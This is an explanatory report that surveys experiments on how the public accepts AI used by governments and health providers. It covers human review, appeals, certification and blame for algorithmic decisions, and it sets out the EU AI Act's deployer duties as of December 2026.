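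### What changes people's minds about AI in government

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* reports an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv that examined whether people form better-founded views of AI once they have dealt with it themselves. The participants were more than 1,500 American workers on an online job platform.

The workers wanted a task that paid $3 rather than $1. Margalit and Raviv told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had judged whether they were suited to it, but had actually assigned them at random. Everyone then did the same work, classifying eight comments by experts. Each worker's comments were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, a different employer invited the workers to a seemingly unrelated survey on whether algorithms should replace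 officials in deciding matters such as parole, food assistance and police patrols.

Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort. But their views on AI in public policy were no different, whether or not the algorithm had given them the better-paid task.

The comments changed people's views, though hardly at all on parole. Support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher among people who had read positive comments about AI, and 8 points lower among those who had read negative ones, than among those who had read about fashion. Even people who were sceptical at the start became more favourable after reading positive comments.

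The workers had dealt with the algorithm only briefly, and it belonged to a private employer. They may have seen no connection between a $3 task and parole. Losing a visa or a welfare payment because of a government's algorithm might affect people's views much more.

The effect of the comments is encouraging because it suggests that people will consider evidence they didn't expect. But it also means that a deployer could win acceptance by publicising its system's successes and keeping quiet about its failures, which wouldn't strengthen its right to use the system.

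### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A deployer can have clear legal authority and still lose the public's acceptance. The Dutch tax authorities were responsible for paying childcare benefits and looking for fraud. They wrongly accused thousands of families, helped by an algorithm that took nationality into account. The public outcry led the government to resign in January 2021.

In Lazar's terms, the right body was in charge, but it used its power badly and without proper procedures. Putting a more popular organisation's name on the same algorithm would not have helped the families. Officials also demanded crushing repayments, so the scandal can't show how people would react to a biased algorithm alone.

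Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats again in the election that March, so the outcry did not mean that voters had rejected the government's right to rule. People can accept a government's right to rule and still find the way it used an algorithm unacceptable.

### Accepting without knowing, rejecting out of loyalty

Few Dutch people knew about the algorithm before the scandal broke, so few could have objected to it. Their silence was not evidence that the tax authorities had a right to use nationality in it.

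American parents also changed their minds about an algorithm when they learned more about it. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, surveyed 4,378 current and former parents of schoolchildren about a school district that couldn't afford tutors for every pupil who needed one. Each parent compared a predictive algorithm with one of four other ways to choose pupils, such as a lottery or the judgement of school counsellors. Overall, 63% thought the algorithm was fairer. The parents then read that it had wrongly rated children who moved around a lot, often from poorer families, as not needing help. After reading this, only 43% said the district should use it.

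The two questions differed, so the 20-point gap doesn't measure the effect exactly. But among parents who had called the algorithm fairer, 37% advised against using it once they knew about the bias. The figure was about 44% for parents with no more than a high school education and 34% for those with a degree. Johnson and Zhang point out that less educated parents are closer to the families the algorithm failed. A majority can therefore accept a system partly because its mistakes fall on other people.

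Low acceptance can be as poor a guide as high acceptance to whether a deployer has the right to decide by AI. Americans' support for letting AI set interest rates depended partly on whether they had just read that a Democratic or a Republican president had appointed the head of the central bank. If public acceptance gave the bank the right to set rates by AI, that right would depend partly on which appointment people had heard about most recently.

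An elected government doesn't lose the right to use AI in its tax office because opposition voters dislike it. Those voters may still have good reason to object, since a government could use such a system to single out its opponents for audits. Evidence that it had done so would count against its right to use the system, even if most of the public still approved.

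## What should oversight do if people judge an AI by who runs it?

Oversight should produce evidence of how well an AI works and get that evidence to the people who rely on it. Many popular safeguards do little of this. For example, letting a person review an AI's output can make people more willing to use it while making its decisions slightly worse. Approval from a respected body also raises acceptance, but few experiments have checked whether it helps people rely on the systems that work well.

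### Human review

Horvath and colleagues tested human review in their survey of UK residents. Besides work visas, they asked about two kinds of parking permit. Officials had little discretion over the first, which was based on where people lived, and a lot over the second, which was based on people's needs and caring responsibilities. The table shows how each change affected the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points.

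| Change | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials make 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Officials make 50% instead of none | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Officials make 75% instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| No right of appeal instead of one | −9 | −11 | −12 |

People slightly preferred more human involvement for visas and for the simpler parking permits. When officials had a lot of discretion, people seemed to want them to make only a quarter of the decision, perhaps because they saw the algorithm as protection against favouritism. However, neither that 4-point gain nor the 3-point gains are statistically significant by the usual standard. It is also hard to know what people imagined when they read that a computer made 75% of a decision.

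An extra 10 percentage points of accuracy raised support for a visa system twice as much as having officials make most of the decision. If involving officials lowered accuracy by more than about 5 percentage points, people would probably prefer to leave them out.

Human review can lower accuracy, as Sele and Chugunova found in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024). They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American pupils' maths scores from short profiles. Participants chose between a statistical model's predictions and another person's, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some had to submit the prediction they chose unchanged, while others could adjust it.

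People who could adjust the model's predictions chose to use it 73% of the time, compared with 66% for people who couldn't. But the adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. Final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles when people could adjust them and 17.4 when they couldn't.

The reviewers were also bad at catching serious mistakes. They adjusted 64% of the predictions with smaller errors, but 60% of those that were at least 26 percentiles off. When they adjusted a very inaccurate prediction, they changed it by less than they changed the others. They saw only the facts that the model had used and never learned the right answers, so they had little chance of spotting its worst errors. An official who can interview an applicant or check a document might do better.

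In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people forecast better when they could adjust a model's forecasts, because more of them then used the model. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by an average of 22 percentiles, the model's by 17.4 and adjusted ones by 18.0. If 32% of people use a model they can't adjust and 76% use one they can, as in one of those experiments, allowing adjustments reduces the average error from 20.5 to 19.0 percentiles. Human review can therefore improve decisions if it persuades people to use a better system, even when the reviewers' changes make its results worse. It doesn't have this benefit if an organisation would have used the system anyway.

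Some reviewers rarely change an AI's assessment. Staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictive value (the share of people it flags who do reoffend) is only 18%. They see its assessment first, then click one button to confirm it or another to change it. If they had to record their own view first, they would at least have something to compare the system's assessment with.

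People might accept less accurate decisions in return for human control. In *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) planned an experiment to measure this with about 2,200 UK adults, using tools that help social workers decide which children to investigate. In some versions, the tool only makes a recommendation, while in others a social worker who disagrees must explain why the tool is wrong. Requiring an explanation could deter careless changes, but it could also make accepting a bad recommendation easier than challenging it.

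### Appeals

In the permit survey, losing the right to appeal reduced support by 9 to 12 points, at least twice the increase from any level of human involvement. People may care more about being able to challenge a mistake than about having an official involved from the start.

The survey can't show how many mistakes appeals would correct. Suppose a visa office makes 1,000 mistakes, wrongly refusing 500 applicants and wrongly accepting another 500. Those wrongly accepted won't appeal. If a fifth of those wrongly refused appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct 80 of the 1,000 mistakes.

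Appeals can still reveal a wider problem if someone counts them. A sudden rise in successful appeals from one group of applicants would be a good reason to examine the system. Publishing the figures would help outsiders spot problems too, though a low number of appeals might only mean that few people knew they could appeal.

### Naming the deployer

The effects of requiring every AI to display its deployer's name would vary. The name can inform people, as when it reminds the woman with the worn knee that her insurer would have to pay for surgery. It can polarise them, as Grok's did. People can also ignore it when weighing the advice, which may explain why an American or Chinese label made no reliable difference to how persuasive a chatbot was.

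A trusted name can also hide an unfamiliar supplier. If the health service buys a chatbot from a small company and puts its own logo on it, patients may assume that the health service's doctors wrote or checked the answers. The health service has a reason not to name the supplier, because people in the visa survey were less willing to accept a system built by a private company. It would inform patients better by naming both organisations and saying whether it had tested the version in use and whether either organisation gained from particular advice.

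### Audits and certificates

Patients in the United States are more willing to accept medical AI that a respected body has approved. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a medical facility where an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each pair. The table shows how much each feature of a visit raised the chance that people chose it.

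| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +33 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19 |
| Clinician present | no clinician | +18 |
| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator | not approved | +11 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group | not certified | +11 |
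| Certified by the local hospital | not certified | +8 |

The FDA and the Mayo Clinic had the same effect on acceptance, so people apparently didn't mind whether the overseer was a government agency. The local hospital's certificate raised acceptance about 70% as much as FDA approval did. This is a little worrying, because a local hospital may be certifying an AI that it uses itself.

Approval could also make up for poor performance. If the effects add together, approval by both the FDA and the Mayo Clinic is worth 22 points, slightly more than the difference between an AI as good as a general practitioner and one that is worse. A careless overseer with a famous name could therefore lead many people to accept a bad system.

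An overseer's approval raised acceptance even though people could already see how well the AI performed. Perhaps they didn't fully believe the performance claims and thought the overseer had checked them. They may also have expected the overseer to check other things, such as safety.

People seem less interested in what an audit involves. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Mentioning regulatory approval made people more likely to trust and accept the app, as did high accuracy and oversight by the patient's own health care provider. It mattered less whether the company looked for safety problems in advance or waited for them to appear. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since every label contained some information about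 safety audits, while only some mentioned a regulator.

Certificates had no clear effect in a German experiment about money. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest some of it. Some read that the bank's AI had a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation known for car inspections. Others read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the AI worked as intended, and others got no assurance. (A fourth group had a human adviser.)

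| Assurance about the AI | Average investment | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | €51,673 | 3.16 |
| TÜV certificate | €54,454 | 3.06 |
| Mathematical proof | €56,020 | 3.04 |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. People then learned how their investment had done after five years. Those whose adviser had made 10% a year trusted it far more than those whose adviser had lost 3% a year, by 1.25 standard deviations. They had also read that the market was partly responsible, so the result was weak evidence of the adviser's skill. People responded much more to it than to the proof, although a proof that an AI always follows a client's risk preferences is strong evidence on that point. (It doesn't show that the AI will make money.)

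The certificate might have been more effective if participants hadn't also read that it did not ensure the AI worked correctly. Each German participant saw only one adviser, while the American patients saw several systems, which probably drew their attention to differences in approval. People outside an experiment often meet one system at a time, so the American results may overstate how much they would notice a certificate.

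None of these experiments varied both the deployer and the overseer, so they can't show whether trust moves from one to the other. Suppose 60% of people would accept a hospital's AI and 45% would accept the same AI from an insurer. If FDA approval raised those figures to 66% and 63%, the gap would fall from 15 points to 3, and people would be relying less on the deployer's name. If approval instead raised each figure by 11 points, people would trust the overseer but care just as much about the deployer. Researchers could test this by adding a hospital or an insurer as the deployer in the descriptions used by Bracic and colleagues.

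If trust did move to the overseer, people might judge the overseer by who it is instead. Someone who thinks a regulator serves the other party could dismiss its audits. But people may care more about the overseer's goals than its identity. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, prioritising safety over innovation raised support for a regulatory proposal by 12 points, about four times as much as putting governments rather than companies in charge. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between governments and companies.

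### Who gets the blame?

An official who relies on an algorithm might hope to blame it when something goes wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would accept this excuse. In their first experiment, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver later killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge had either decided alone or had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

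People blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by 9% of the scale. Rejecting the algorithm's advice to send the driver to prison raised blame by about 6%. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. People also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. The more people trusted experts, the more they blamed the judge for rejecting the algorithm's advice. People seemed to blame the judge for following the advice partly because they believed the judge should have relied more on their own judgement.

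Officials who follow an algorithm's recommendation may not realise that the public will still hold them responsible. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected some of the blame for mistakes to fall on the recommendation. If so, telling judges that the public will still hold them responsible might make them think harder before following one.

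But blame is a poor way to improve decisions, because people can only blame a judge for mistakes they can see. When a judge jails someone who would not have reoffended, nobody finds out. Fear of blame may therefore lead judges to jail too many people, with or without an algorithm. An auditor could check for this by measuring how often released defendants reoffend when their risk scores are similar to those of defendants who were jailed.

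The algorithm in these experiments came from unnamed "computer scientists and criminal justice experts", so the results don't show whether people would blame a judge more for trusting a company's product.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act places most of its duties for deployers on those that use high-risk systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires these deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

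Some deployers must assess how an AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. This duty depends partly on who the deployer is, and covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The woman's insurer would have to assess a system that set her premium, but not necessarily the chatbot that advised her about her knee.

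Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Make clear that a chatbot is an AI (mainly the provider's duty) | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
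| Disclose deepfakes | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| Tell people when a high-risk system helps decide about them | From 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | From 2 December 2027 |

High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, has until 2 August 2028 to comply. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make an important decision about them. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps the original date for this right but postpones the rules that define high-risk systems, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

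The rule on chatbots requires them to be recognisable as AI but doesn't require the deployer's name, although EU data protection law separately requires organisations to identify themselves when they collect personal data. The chatbot rule may not change how people respond to advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a label that only identified the adviser as an AI had no detectable effect compared with no label. The rule could matter more when people would otherwise think they were talking to a person.

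Under the Act, an organisation that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system normally takes on the provider's duties, unless a contract allocates them differently. This gives a trusted body a reason to check a supplier's system before putting its name on it. However, this rule has also been postponed.

### Telling reliable systems from unreliable ones

A certificate helps people choose only if good systems are more likely to get one than bad systems. Suppose half of all medical chatbots are reliable. If 90% of the reliable ones and 80% of the unreliable ones have a certificate, a certified chatbot has a 53% chance of being reliable (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)), barely above the 50% chance for one chosen at random. If only 10% of the unreliable ones have a certificate, the chance rises to 90%. A patient can't tell from the logo alone how strict the certifier is.

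A promise of human review mainly reassures people. It doesn't help them distinguish good systems from bad ones, because the deployer of a bad system can make that promise just as easily. The same is true of a certificate that any paying company can get. Appeals do more, since they can correct mistakes, but people can't use a right to appeal to judge in advance whether a system is reliable.

Published results from independent tests are more useful. In the experiment with AI lie detectors, knowing the systems' accuracy made people rely less on the weaker ones, but they still relied too little on the best. Deployers could also tell people later whether the advice they followed was right.

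Patients can't be expected to read an audit before asking an AI about a sore knee. A certifier could do most of this checking for them by refusing weak systems, withdrawing certificates when a new version performs worse, and publishing how many applicants fail. People could then keep trusting a familiar name, but only systems that had passed a test could use it.
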